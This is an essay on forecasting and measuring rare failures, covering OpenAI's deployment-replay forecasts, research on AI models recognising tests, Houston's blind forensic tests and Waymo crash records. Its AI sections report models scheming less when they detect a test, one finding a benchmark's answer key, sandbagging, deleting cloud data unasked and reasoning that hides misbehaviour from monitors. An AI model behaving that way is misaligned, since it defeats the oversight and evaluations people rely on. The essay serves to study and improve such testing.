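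The forecast of calculator hacking for GPT-5.4 was badly wrong. The simulation suggested the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2. At that rate, 10 million replies would include 3,520 cases, rather than the 170 forecast.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The threshold of about 3 in 100,000 comes from reasoning similar to the rule of three. A behaviour at that rate would be expected to appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The team allowed for up to ten unknown behaviours, so the chance of missing any of them is at most 5 percent. The calculation assumes that the audit always notices a behaviour that appears 10 times or more.

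A test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) casts some doubt on this assumption, though it involved a different program, which monitors coding agents. Testers removed the description of a kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, then gave it serious examples of that kind. The monitor still gave 95 percent of them at least the second-highest severity rating that any real case had received. But it rated fewer than half of them high enough to reach the level that human reviewers mainly look at.

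### Was it the replay or the conversations?

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these effects, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. Let *F* be the forecast, *S* the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and *R* the rate in real use. Then

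*F*/*R* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*R*)

*F* and *S* share the same model and replay software, so *F*/*S* measures the effect of using older conversations. *S* and *R* share the same model and source of conversations, so *S*/*R* measures the error that the replay introduces.

The replay caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst of the 20 forecasts would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that the replay generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this. That is encouraging, because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can foresee what people will ask. But errors from the replay sometimes partly cancel errors from changes in what people ask, so a better replay could make some forecasts worse.

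Misbehaviour rates also change while a model is in use. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. The GPT-5.2 conversations used for the forecasts ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before the team began measuring GPT-5.4's behaviour. More recent conversations might have given better forecasts, but it is hard to be sure because OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods.

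### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its next action depends on systems outside the conversation. One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites, which may have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous, since it could do the damage that the researchers are trying to forecast.

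OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to imitate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model writes the response the real tool would probably have given. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks OpenAI's staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. They showed an AI judge a real and a simulated continuation of each task and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time.

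The team then gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The simulator could run many of the agent's commands on the copied code and return the actual results. When the simulator had these resources, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5 percent of the time, almost the same as guessing.

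That figure applies to one judge, after eight rounds in which the team alternately improved the simulator and the judge. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in simulated tasks as it had in the real ones, which is more convincing evidence. Even so, the simulator is likely to be least realistic when the new model takes a very different approach from the old one, because the record of the original task is then less useful.

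### From experiment to routine use

OpenAI has published forecasts with several models since its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which used them mainly to check for large increases in misbehaviour. For GPT-5.6, in July 2026, it replayed the same GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and compared the results. This cancels any bias in the replay that affects both models equally. When OpenAI compared replayed with real GPT-5.5 conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour.

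But OpenAI had changed its software so much since making the GPT-5.5 forecasts that it could not fairly compare them with what happened. A developer that keeps improving its method can easily lose the ability to check its earlier forecasts. Keeping the old version running until the results are in would avoid this.

One later forecast did hold up. Simulated coding tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model.

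For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated the same 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a change in the monitor's sensitivity might explain part of it. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. If the monitor were only 47 percent as likely to catch a severe failure by Astra as one by Sol, the two models would have the same true rate of severe misbehaviour. Astra also mentioned more often than Sol that it might be in a test, which could have affected how it behaved.

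### What old conversations leave out

A simulation can reveal only failures that occur in reply to the messages it uses. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards might help, as Williams and colleagues suggest.

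The same limit applies to the worst behaviour in the Astra simulation. The monitor has a higher severity level for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan, and it gave no run that rating. Even if the monitor were perfect, the rule of three would only bound the rate of such actions at about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

More data would not help with requests that people start making only after a model can fulfil them. If a new assistant is the first that can manage a bank account, last month's conversations will contain hardly any requests to move money. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, from four releases in one series, are not evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

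The published evidence on how well the forecasts work also comes from a single company, so it does not meet PCAST's condition that separate groups reach similar conclusions. No other developer seems to have published forecasts of this kind and checked them against its own users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) came closest in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replaying public chat logs with 15 models from four developers. Both work on OpenAI's project, and they had no real conversations from the other companies to check their results against.

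## Testing without the system knowing it is a test

Replaying real conversations also gives the model few clues that it is being tested. This matters because people often work more carefully when they know someone is checking, and AI models sometimes behave differently too. Researchers have compared declared tests with disguised ones since the 1970s, and a forensic laboratory in Houston has included hundreds of disguised tests in its ordinary casework.

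### Declared tests and disguised ones

In an open proficiency test, examiners know that the samples are a test. In a blind test, the samples look like ordinary casework. ("Blind" can also mean that examiners don't know the right answers. The examiners in the 2011 fingerprint study were blind in that sense, but knew they were taking a test.) Most of the tests that laboratories need for accreditation are open. Even if nobody told them, examiners could often recognize these tests from the packaging, paperwork and case numbers.

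In 1977, LaMotte and three colleagues published a comparison in which laboratories received both declared test samples and test samples disguised as routine submissions. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019), the laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on the disguised samples. If they had only been more cautious about reporting positives when they knew it was a test, they would have made fewer false positives but more false negatives. They made fewer of both on the declared samples, so they probably took more care over them. Instruments have improved since 1977, so the gap may be a different size today.

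Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, used a similar design with fifty commercial laboratories. They submitted samples of drug-free urine, some spiked with common drugs at the levels casual use would produce, both openly and blind. Testing the same laboratories both ways is important because a difference between open and blind results might otherwise only reflect a difference between laboratories.

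Blind tests also cover more of the work than open tests, which mainly check the analysis. A disguised sample passes through the same storage, paperwork and hand-offs as real evidence. Blind testing may also improve the work, because examiners who can't tell which cases are tests have a reason to be careful with all of them. Hundl and colleagues cite research by Cowan and Koppl suggesting that it can cut error rates by as much as 46 percent, depending on how biased the examiners are and what penalties they face.

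### How Houston disguises its tests

The Houston Forensic Science Center, whose firearms results came up earlier, serves mainly the city's police. It began blind testing with blood-alcohol samples in September 2015 and had extended it to six disciplines by 2018. A Quality Division runs the programme. The division is separate from the laboratory sections and reports directly to senior management, so in most disciplines the people who prepare a test have no part in analysing it. The procedure is roughly as follows:

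1. The division studies real casework to learn which items, offences, packaging and wording are typical.
2. It fabricates a case file. The case number comes from the police records system, the suspect's name from a fake-name website, and the address from an online map of Houston.
3. Staff make the evidence and record the expected answer. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the supplier's label and put the tubes in a standard police kit. For a drugs case, they often use real drugs that the police were about to destroy.
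4. They pack the item as the police would and take it to the police property room, which gives it a barcode.
5. For most kinds of evidence, the division requests the analysis in the name of a real police officer who has agreed to this. It then tells the officer about the test, so that the officer won't give it away if an analyst calls with a question.
6. When the report comes back, the division compares it with the expected answer.

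The target is about 5 percent of each section's monthly casework. By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 samples. Analysts had completed 901 of them and recognised 51 as tests. Of the 901, 40 were second opinions on firearms evidence in which the examiners knew they were taking part in a check. Excluding those, analysts recognised 51 of 861, or about 6 percent. The share varied a lot between disciplines. For example, analysts recognised 31 of 284 drug cases but only 1 of 107 fingerprint comparisons.

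Small details gave the tests away. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so Quality Division staff started writing with the wrong hand. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples had almost identical chemical readings. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold one. One firearms examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly concluded that it was a test, although she had never examined that gun.

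An analyst who correctly identifies a test gets a coffee-shop gift card, and one who reports a real case as a test pays a dollar. The reward makes analysts look for tests more than they otherwise would, but they have to explain what gave each test away, which helps the division improve the next one. The count of 51 includes only the tests that analysts reported, so it would miss any that an analyst suspected but didn't mention.

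The laboratory rated all 901 results satisfactory. If these had been independent cases of a single kind, the rule of three would put the upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 300. But the cases involved very different kinds of work, and "satisfactory" was a generous standard. An analyst who found no fingerprints on an object could still pass by using the right sequence of techniques. In one case the laboratory overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work. It changed its procedure afterwards but did not count the case as a failure. In 8 of the 40 second opinions, the two examiners at first reached different conclusions. The record is good evidence that the laboratory handles ordinary cases competently, but it doesn't establish an error rate. Hundl and colleagues describe measuring one as a future goal.

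### What the disguise costs and what it leaves out

In 2018, the laboratory spent about $30,000 on supplies for the blind tests, nearly all of it on blood tubes, and about $28,000 on open tests from outside suppliers. Most other materials were almost free, because staff could use their own fingerprints, old phones and drugs due for destruction. The main cost is labour. Five people worked on the programme alongside their other duties, and Hundl and colleagues think that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff to maintain one. The laboratory also needs a police force willing to share its records system and let its officers' names be used.

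Some parts of the work are very hard to test this way. The staff who supply the fingerprints are already in the state and federal databases under their real names, so their prints can be added under false names only to a local database. For property crimes and other nonviolent offences, examiners search only the local database, so the fingerprint tests are limited to those offences and leave out violent crimes, where a false match could do the most harm. A safeguard also keeps the DNA profiles of staff out of the national database, so a DNA test ends before the search that would identify a suspect in a real case.

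### How easily models recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues measured it for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by giving complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 5.38 percent of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests. The conventional tests included mathematics questions, programming tasks and attempts to tempt the model into deception, and some had never been public.

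The clues, which included exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py, were about as subtle as Houston's neat handwriting. Some of the apparent mistakes about real conversations were also understandable, because the users were testing the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

Williams and colleagues also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before its answers. They looked for statements that it was in a test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will monitor or grade the answer. The table compares real conversations with two groups of tests, one for scheming (covertly pursuing aims that the developer doesn't want) and one for reward hacking:

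| Measure | Tests for scheming and reward hacking | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Written reasoning states that it is a test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Written reasoning contains metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones. The match is loose, but even 2.6 times 5.38 percent is only 14 percent, far below the rate for conventional tests. The comparison was also favourable because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might recognise the test from the change of style.

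### Asking twelve models

For *EvalDetectBench*, a project involving the UK AI Security Institute, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built a public tool that measures how well a model can tell tests from real use. It works on any model that outsiders can query. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including ordinary chats and long coding sessions. They showed a model each transcript and asked up to five questions about it, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) or whether the requester already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. Each transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

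The measure of a model's performance is AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random real one. A model that guesses would get 0.5 and a perfect one would get 1. An advantage of AUROC is that it doesn't change if the questions make a model more suspicious of every transcript by the same amount. The twelve models tested got between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

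These results are well above chance but less extreme than OpenAI's. Much of the difference probably comes from the transcripts, since Li and colleagues took their examples of real use from public collections that contain a lot of coding work by several models.

Li and colleagues also found that a model's apparent awareness depends on which question it is asked. For example, GPT-5.4 almost always said that a set of realistic professional tasks had a practical motive, but it usually said that the same transcripts came from a benchmark. Both answers make sense, because a benchmark can contain practical tasks. They therefore use a fifth of the transcripts to choose the questions that work best for each model. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by as much as 0.08.

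A model's writing style also affects how realistic its sessions seem to a judge. Li and colleagues took real coding sessions by six models and had each of the six judge all of them. Every judge rated the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, as most like real use. Which model wrote the replies explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores, when ideally it would have explained none. Having the judge rewrite up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. A developer who compares a new model's tests with an older model's conversations could therefore mistake a difference in style for a sign of a test.

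The biggest weakness of this approach is that the question itself suggests there may be a test. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without prompting, which is reasonable if the model answers honestly, but nobody has established that it does.

Some models may recognise a test only by its format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 fairly small models that anyone can download. The best got an AUROC of 0.714 at telling tests from real use, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. They then used prompts in which tests and real use each appeared in both benchmark and casual formatting. The best result fell to 0.622, and one model that had previously got 0.676 fell to 0.508, almost the same as guessing. For models like that one, changing the format would be an easy way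 to disguise a test.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

A Houston analyst who recognises that a bag of cocaine was planted as a test may still analyse it as usual. Similarly, a model can recognise a test without behaving differently, so a high recognition rate doesn't prove that a test result is wrong.

Some of the best evidence that models can behave differently when they recognise a test comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained models not to scheme, and covert actions became rarer in their tests. But the trained models also reasoned more often about whether they were being tested, which might have explained the improvement. To check, the researchers altered that reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing thoughts about being in a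 test made covert actions more common, while adding such thoughts made them less common.

The researchers changed the reasoning directly, so this is much better evidence than a correlation. At least part of the apparent improvement seems to have depended on the models recognising the test. It is less clear how the models would behave in real use because, as Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, a scheming test with the suspicious thoughts removed still differs from ordinary work in many other ways.

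Other researchers have found smaller or less consistent effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these studies. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added or removed statements about tests in the reasoning of openly available models, and this had at most small effects on the answers. Abdelnabi and Salem instead changed models' internal signals, which did affect safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the effect depended on the model.

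Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, first as written and then with four kinds of added framing. Of the 140 comparisons, 21 showed a statistically significant change in how often a model complied. On average, models complied with 18.0 percent of the original requests, 13.2 percent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 percent when it said that the situation was real. The models seem to have become more careful whenever the prompt suggested that the answer mattered, so the experiment is weak evidence that they behave better in tests than in real use.

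The result also depended on the grader. An AI grader found the 21 significant changes, while a keyword search found only one. Results can also depend on whether refusals or compliance are measured. In a separate experiment with one model and 2,587 pairs of prompts, describing a task as hypothetical reduced outright refusals from 16.5 to 10.7 percent, but compliance barely changed, from 11.2 to 11.4 percent, because most of the missing refusals became ambiguous answers.

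A model that recognizes a test of ability can score higher or lower as a result. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, when it worked out which benchmark the questions came from, found the answer key and used it. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

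These studies show that recognising a test changes how some models behave in some tests, by an amount nobody can predict. Results from one model are a poor guide to another, especially since many of the studies that found small effects used models well behind the frontier. A developer who wants to rule out an effect has to look for it in the specific model and behaviour they care about.

### Awareness that is never written down

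Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions tests in its written reasoning. A falling count is hard to interpret because the model may be recognising fewer tests or just mentioning them less. Donnelly and colleagues cite an example from the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being in a test in 11.0 percent of cases, and its successor, Opus 4.6, in only 2.3 percent. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, the share of tests they identified rose from 12.5 to 45.5 percent.

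Asking a model afterwards whether it recognised a test isn't reliable, because the question itself may suggest the idea. Researchers can't rely on where a prompt came from either, since real users sometimes test a model and some benchmark questions look completely ordinary. There is therefore normally no ground truth about whether the model recognised a test in any single conversation.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside the model instead. They built a linear probe, a simple detector that computes a score from a model's internal values, using 16 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they described the other party as a real user or an evaluator. In each of six openly available models, the probe distinguished benchmark prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in the network.

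However, the probe was almost useless for predicting which answers would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than with random probes. For every model, at least 93.9 percent of answers contained no sign of test awareness. When Heidari and colleagues changed a model's internal values in the direction that the probe associated with tests, most of the models they tried mentioned tests more often. The probe had therefore found something that influences what models write, but it could not reliably show whether a model had recognised a test in a particular conversation.

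To check such methods properly, researchers need a model whose awareness of being tested they can verify even when it doesn't write about it. Donnelly and colleagues built one from the open model Qwen3.5-27B. They first trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models, called X100, that print the section sign (§) whenever they believe they are in a test. They then trained it on edited examples to stop it reasoning about tests or the sign. The resulting model still prints the sign in many answers but seldom writes that it is in a test.

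The sign responds strongly to what the model is told. This table shows how often it appeared when the instructions identified the model as an X100 and said nothing else, and when they added a statement about testing:

| Prompts | No statement | "This is an evaluation" | "This is not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
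| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

(The column headings paraphrase the instructions.)

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict which answers would contain a sign, using the model's internal values from before any sign appeared. They used ten linear probes and two newer methods. The Jacobian Lens translates internal values into words the model is inclined to produce, and an Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about internal values. They prepared all three methods on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the sign meant.

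The median AUROC across four sets of prompts was 0.66 for the probes, 0.72 for the Jacobian Lens and 0.63 for the Activation Oracle, using the best version of each method at the most informative point in the text. The results also varied widely. The Jacobian Lens reached 0.82 on real conversations but only 0.52 on a set of prompts designed to trigger awareness. A tester using it on a new set of prompts could not know which result to expect.

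The sign is an imperfect label, which may explain some of the poor results. It mostly tracks the model's recognition of exam-like questions and misses suspicion about why someone is making a request, which probably matters more in a test for scheming. The sign is also something the model writes down, so if a model recognised a test without showing it, researchers would have no label to check their methods against. Such a model would probably also be harder to detect.

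### What a tester can do

The most direct solution is to use real inputs, as in deployment simulation. Testers have to invent a convincing scenario for situations that past conversations don't include.

A convincing test usually needs an ordinary context as well as realistic tools. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether models would notice hazards while directing a robot in a laboratory or a kitchen. In one task, the robot has to clear a knife off a chopping board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. In early versions, models that met the hazard immediately often suspected a test. Alt therefore put one or two harmless tasks from the same work shift before each hazard, much as Houston hides its tests among real cases.

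Realistic surroundings can change a test's result even if recognizing the test plays no part. Given the same information about a hazard, six models took the unsafe action in 14 percent of cases when they answered questions about an imaginary robot, but in 47 percent when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The three openly available models accounted for the increase. In 73 percent of all unsafe cases, the model pointed out the hazard before going ahead. A developer who tested only with questions would have badly underestimated how often some of these models act unsafely.

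However a test is disguised, testers should measure whether the system recognises it as well as how the system behaves. Nayan and colleagues recommend pairing prompts that pose the same task, one looking like a test and the other like real use, and running identical harmless prompts under both labels to measure how much results vary by chance. In their experiment, this background difference averaged 0.14 percentage points, too small to explain changes of five or six points. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test is not a good substitute, because the model may have recognised the test in many of the remaining runs without mentioning it.

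Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as

ED = *P*_T − *P*_D

where *P*_T is the rate of some behaviour in settings that look like tests and *P*_D is the rate in settings that look like real use. A single average can't reveal this difference. Suppose that one model misbehaves in 10 percent of realistic settings and never in obvious tests, while another misbehaves in 5 percent of both. On an equal mix of the two settings, both models have a rate of 5 percent, but the first would misbehave twice as often in real use.

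The difference between a model's behavior in tests and in real use can also reverse a conclusion. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and its developer claims that the rate in real use is at most 10 percent. If tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25 percent and the claim is false.

Some conclusions hold even if the model recognises the test. If a model breaks into a computer network during a test without cheating, it has the ability to do so whether or not it knew it was being tested. A low rate of misbehaviour is much less reliable evidence, because a model that recognises the test may suppress the behaviour the testers are trying to measure.

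A developer should therefore report a low rate together with the conditions that produced it. With invented numbers, a report might read:

In conventional tests, the assistant misreported its tool use in 1 of 10,000 runs, and a separate copy of the model labelled 99 percent of the transcripts as tests. In replayed conversations, the copy labelled 8 percent of the transcripts as tests, and the assistant misreported its tool use in 6 of 10,000 runs, which is the only one of the two rates that estimates ordinary use.

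When a tester can't create a realistic version of the situation, the honest course may be to give no verdict on real use. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model. The model's output referred to being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

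## What a record of use can show

A system in everyday use constantly meets real conditions, without anyone having to stage a disguised test. A long history with few known failures can be good evidence that the system works, though people often cite it as proof. Its value as evidence depends heavily on how many failures nobody noticed.

### One known mistake in eleven million

In *United States v. Baines* (Holloway, 2009), the defendant's lawyers asked the court to exclude evidence that a fingerprint on a pistol magazine was his. An FBI fingerprint specialist, Agent Meagher, testified that the bureau made about a million identifications a year and about one erroneous identification every 11 years, so its known error rate was one in 11 million. Under cross-examination, he said that the FBI had no statistics from which anyone could calculate its analysts' error rates. The trial judge admitted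 the evidence, and the appeals court upheld that decision.

PCAST called the fallacy obvious because the witness had assumed that every casework error had come to light. A wrong identification normally comes to light only if somebody has independent evidence of whose print it is. In the Madrid bombing case, the FBI withdrew its match after Spanish police matched the print to another man. Few cases have a second police force working on the same print. In the Baines case, a colleague checked the match, but the first examiner had given that colleague his notes and marked copies of the prints.

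The effect of undiscovered errors is easy to calculate. Let *N* be the number of identifications, *p* the share that are wrong, and *d* the chance that a wrong one comes to light. The expected number of known errors, *K*, is *dpN*, so the estimate of the error rate is

*p* = *K*/(*dN*)

With one known error in 11 million identifications, the results are:

| Share of errors that come to light | Estimated number of errors | Estimated error rate | Upper confidence bound |
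|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 1 in 50 | 50 | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 46,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 230 |

(The bounds use the figure of 4.74 for one failure.)

The FBI's record was equally compatible with all three rows, because it contained no information about *d*. Other evidence suggests that the truth was far from the first row. PCAST puts the false positive rate in the FBI's own fingerprint studies at around one in several hundred, though that is not a share of declared matches. Meagher himself cited a study in which 92 participants made two errors in 5,861 identifications. Verifiers caught both errors, but the error rate before verification was about 1 in 2,900, far higher than 1 in 11 million.

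Jurors may be inclined to believe that fingerprint examiners almost never make false matches. PCAST describes an online experiment in which mock jurors estimated that a qualified examiner would wrongly match two fingerprints about once in 5.5 million comparisons.

### Four conditions for a usable record

People can estimate a system's failure rate from its history of use only if they notice the failures, or know what share of them they notice. They also have to count the exposure, meaning the number of cases, miles or hours in which the system could have failed. The system has to stay the same throughout, and future conditions have to resemble past ones.

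The FBI knew roughly how many identifications it had made, but not how many errors it had missed. Ariane 5's navigation software had worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew a different trajectory.

Driverless cars come much closer to meeting the conditions. A serious crash is hard to overlook, and a car can record its own mileage. But researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, calculated that building a safe record would take a very long time.

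### Where 275 million miles comes from

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The US fatality rate they used, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If we treat each mile as an independent case, this is the same calculation as for a test without failures:

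(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. One fatal crash along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

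Ten years later, one company has almost covered that distance by carrying passengers. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its vehicles have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a man died, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that a pedestrian died in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover, when another vehicle threw them into the path of a Waymo.

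The human fatality rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, so leaving out crashes that the driverless car did not cause would bias the comparison.

The rates being compared must also use the same units. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each car has been in one crash per 100 miles. A driverless car that hits a human-driven one after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, yet it would look twice as dangerous compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for both its own cars and human-driven ones. The RAND benchmark counts deaths per mile driven by everyone, which makes it somewhat too strict for a small fleet.

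Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

The evidence about less severe outcomes is much stronger, because they are more common. Waymo publishes these rates per million miles through June 2026:

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
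| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row represents about 3 crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even the upper bound for 3 failures, 7.75, is 87 percent below 58, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

The human benchmark is harder to assess. Waymo must report even minor collisions, while many human drivers never report theirs to the police. To correct for this, Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported, a national estimate that may be wrong for particular cities. Without the correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, but Waymo still has 74 percent fewer injury crashes.

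Another criticism is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo partly addresses this with insurance claims over 25 million miles, reporting that its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models. Nobody seems to have a good count of the miles that sober, attentive drivers cover, so their crash rate is difficult to calculate.

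Some Waymo cars are also empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. That can't explain the drop in airbag deployments, because the airbags work whether or not anyone is in the car. The Verge Today reports that a campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, objects that Waymo has driven only a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. This fails as an objection to the statistics, because the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of Waymo crashes and the size of the difference, just as an opinion poll doesn't need to include a fixed share of the population.

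Where and when Waymo has driven matters more. The benchmark excludes freeways and covers only a few cities, none of which gets much snow. The adjustment for location also ignores the time of day. The results are therefore good evidence about the places where Waymo already operates, but weak evidence about very different conditions, such as a Minnesota highway in January.

Waymo has a stake in its results, but others have reached similar ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, checked crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that in about 50 million driverless miles there were 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, 68 percent fewer than for human drivers. Crashes with injuries were 81 percent fewer, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The results varied between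 cities, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where there was little data.

To get these numbers, the IIHS researchers had to decide which of 736 incidents a reasonable person would have reported, and they kept 22 percent. They could not calculate a rate for any other company, because US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. The crashes they kept included 50 from Cruise and 10 from Zoox, but nobody outside those companies can tell whether those counts are high for the distance driven.

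### New software and stopped school buses

Waymo's record includes many versions of its software. The company had covered just over 220 million miles by the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so almost a fifth of the total comes from the following three months. Pooling versions reduces the statistical uncertainty, but it can hide a change for the worse. If a new version tripled the rate of injury crashes over its first 10 million miles, the pooled rate would rise only from about 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles.

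*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, who defended the RAND calculation but pointed out that it assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo tests each new version of its software before release rather than relying on its mileage to approve it, and uses the crash record afterwards to check that its approval process works.

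Crash counts also leave out failures that happen not to cause a crash. By late January 2026, the Austin school district had reported at least 19 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described one case in which a worker in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt about the situation, and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, so the incident doesn't appear in any of the crash rates above.

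School Transportation News reports in *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* that Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December to fix the software, but its cars kept passing buses despite several attempted corrections. If a child stepped out from behind a bus, the same behaviour would cause a fatal crash, so a record that counts only crashes would reveal the problem too late.

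### How far a clean record reaches

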